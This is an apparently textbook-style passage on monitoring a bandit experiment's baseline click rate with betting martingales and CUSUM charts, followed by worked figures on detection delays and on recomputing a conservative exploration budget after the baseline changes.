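Suppose a company's safety test assumes the baseline's click rate is at most 5%. If the rate rises to 5.5%, a system that explores nearly all the time could lose up to 18% instead of 10%. To detect such a rise, the company multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.1 after each click in the control and by 0.9947 after each visit without one. At a rate of 5%, the average factor is 0.05 × 1.1 + 0.95 × 0.9947 = 1, so the bet is fair. The alarm goes off when wealth reaches 20, which has at most a 5% chance of happening if the rate never exceeds 5%.

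At a rate of 5.5%, the logarithm of wealth grows by about 0.000255 per visit. The typical detection delay is

ln(20)/0.000255 ≈ 11,700 visits,

or less than six hours with 50,000 control visits a day. Smaller changes take much longer to detect, even when the company adjusts the bets to the size of the change.

| Rise in the baseline's click rate | Control visits needed | Delay at 50,000 control visits a day | Delay at 1,000 a day |
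|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0% to 5.5% | 11,700 | 6 hours | 12 days |
| 5.0% to 5.25% | 46,000 | 22 hours | 7 weeks |
| 5.0% to 5.1% | 286,000 | 6 days | 9 months |

These delays assume that the rate rises as soon as the test begins. If it stays at 5% for the first ten days, the gambler loses nearly everything in that time and needs another ten days after the rise to win it back. A long stable period therefore delays the alarm, though the alarm is still valid.

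The company can avoid this by starting a new gambler every day and keeping the old ones running. To keep the total chance of a false alarm below 5%, the gambler who starts on day j has to reach π²j²/(6 × 0.05). For the gambler who starts on day 100, this threshold is about 329,000, which takes only about 50,000 visits, or one day, to reach at a rate of 5.5%.

Lee and Wason mention CUSUM charts, an older quality-control tool, for finding trends after a trial. A CUSUM chart adds up the same kind of evidence but resets to zero whenever the total becomes negative, so it reacts quickly to a change after a stable period. If it runs long enough, it will give a false alarm.

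Both tools raise false alarms if the limit is too low. If the usual page regularly gets 5.5% at weekends, a limit of 5% will cause an alarm every weekend, so the company needs separate limits for weekdays and weekends. If the 5% comes from a log, the limit should be the upper end of the log's interval. A second gambler who bets on a fall in the rate can detect when the baseline has become worse.

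### What to do when the baseline has changed

When the alarm goes off, the company should first check the logging, because a fault there is quick to rule out and would make every later step wrong. It can start with the size of the control. If the system assigns a million visits independently, each with a 5% chance of entering the control, the control should contain 50,000 visits, give or take about 650. A count of 48,000 means that the assignment or the log has a fault. Next, the company can compare clicks in the two groups. If they jumped by the same percentage in both at the same minute, the cause may be a new click counter, which server records or invoices can confirm or rule out. If only the control changed, an engineer should check whether someone altered the old page.

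If these checks don't explain the alarm within an hour or so, the company should halt exploration while it investigates, moving traffic from new designs without a track record to the baseline. A new design that has clearly beaten the concurrent control in recent days can keep running, because that comparison doesn't depend on the old estimate. Halting also speeds up the next step, because with all million daily visits on the baseline, one day of data is enough to estimate a click rate of 5.5% to within 0.8% of its value.

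The company then re-estimates the baseline from records after the change. It should not simply average the records that set off the alarm, because the alarm tends to go off after a lucky run of clicks, which makes that average too high. Records from after the alarm don't have this bias. The company can also safely use a confidence sequence that starts after the change, since it remains valid at any stopping time.

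The company can then recompute the budget by replacing the old value with the new estimate in the affected rounds. Suppose the baseline's click rate rose from 5% to 5.5% ten days before anyone noticed, and the 950,000 daily visits outside the control had a click rate of 4.8%. With a tolerance of 10%, the budget changed each day as follows.

| | Recorded, with a baseline of 5% | Corrected, with a baseline of 5.5% |
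|---|---|---|
| 950,000 exploratory rounds | +2,850 clicks | −1,425 clicks |
| 50,000 control rounds | +250 clicks | +275 clicks |
| Total per day | +3,100 clicks | −1,150 clicks |

If the budget was 5,000 clicks before the change, the company's records now show 36,000, but the correct figure is −6,500. The system has violated its safety guarantee, and the records don't show it. Running only the baseline adds 5,500 clicks a day, so the system needs a little over a day to bring the budget back above zero.

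The date of the change is often uncertain. If a rise affects mainly exploratory rounds, the earliest plausible date is the cautious choice, because each additional affected round lowers the budget. The change may also have affected the new designs. If it did, their old records are out of date, and the company needs to rebuild the algorithm's confidence sets from recent data before exploration resumes.

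The last decision is whether the baseline is still an acceptable fallback. When the promise is relative to the baseline's current reward, a baseline round always adds to the budget, even if the baseline has become terrible. If its click rate has fallen from 5% to 2% because the page no longer loads on new phones, falling back on it still keeps the promise, despite losing most of the revenue. The problem would show up in the budget only if the promise were a fixed level of reward.

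In that case, the company can repair the old page or choose a new baseline. A new design that has beaten the control over several weeks is the natural choice, but the company should measure it again on fresh traffic to avoid the winner's curse. A better baseline also raises the minimum acceptable reward. If the new baseline is 4% better than the old one, a 10% tolerance sets that minimum at 93.6% of the old baseline's reward instead of 90%, so the manager who made the original promise should agree to the change.
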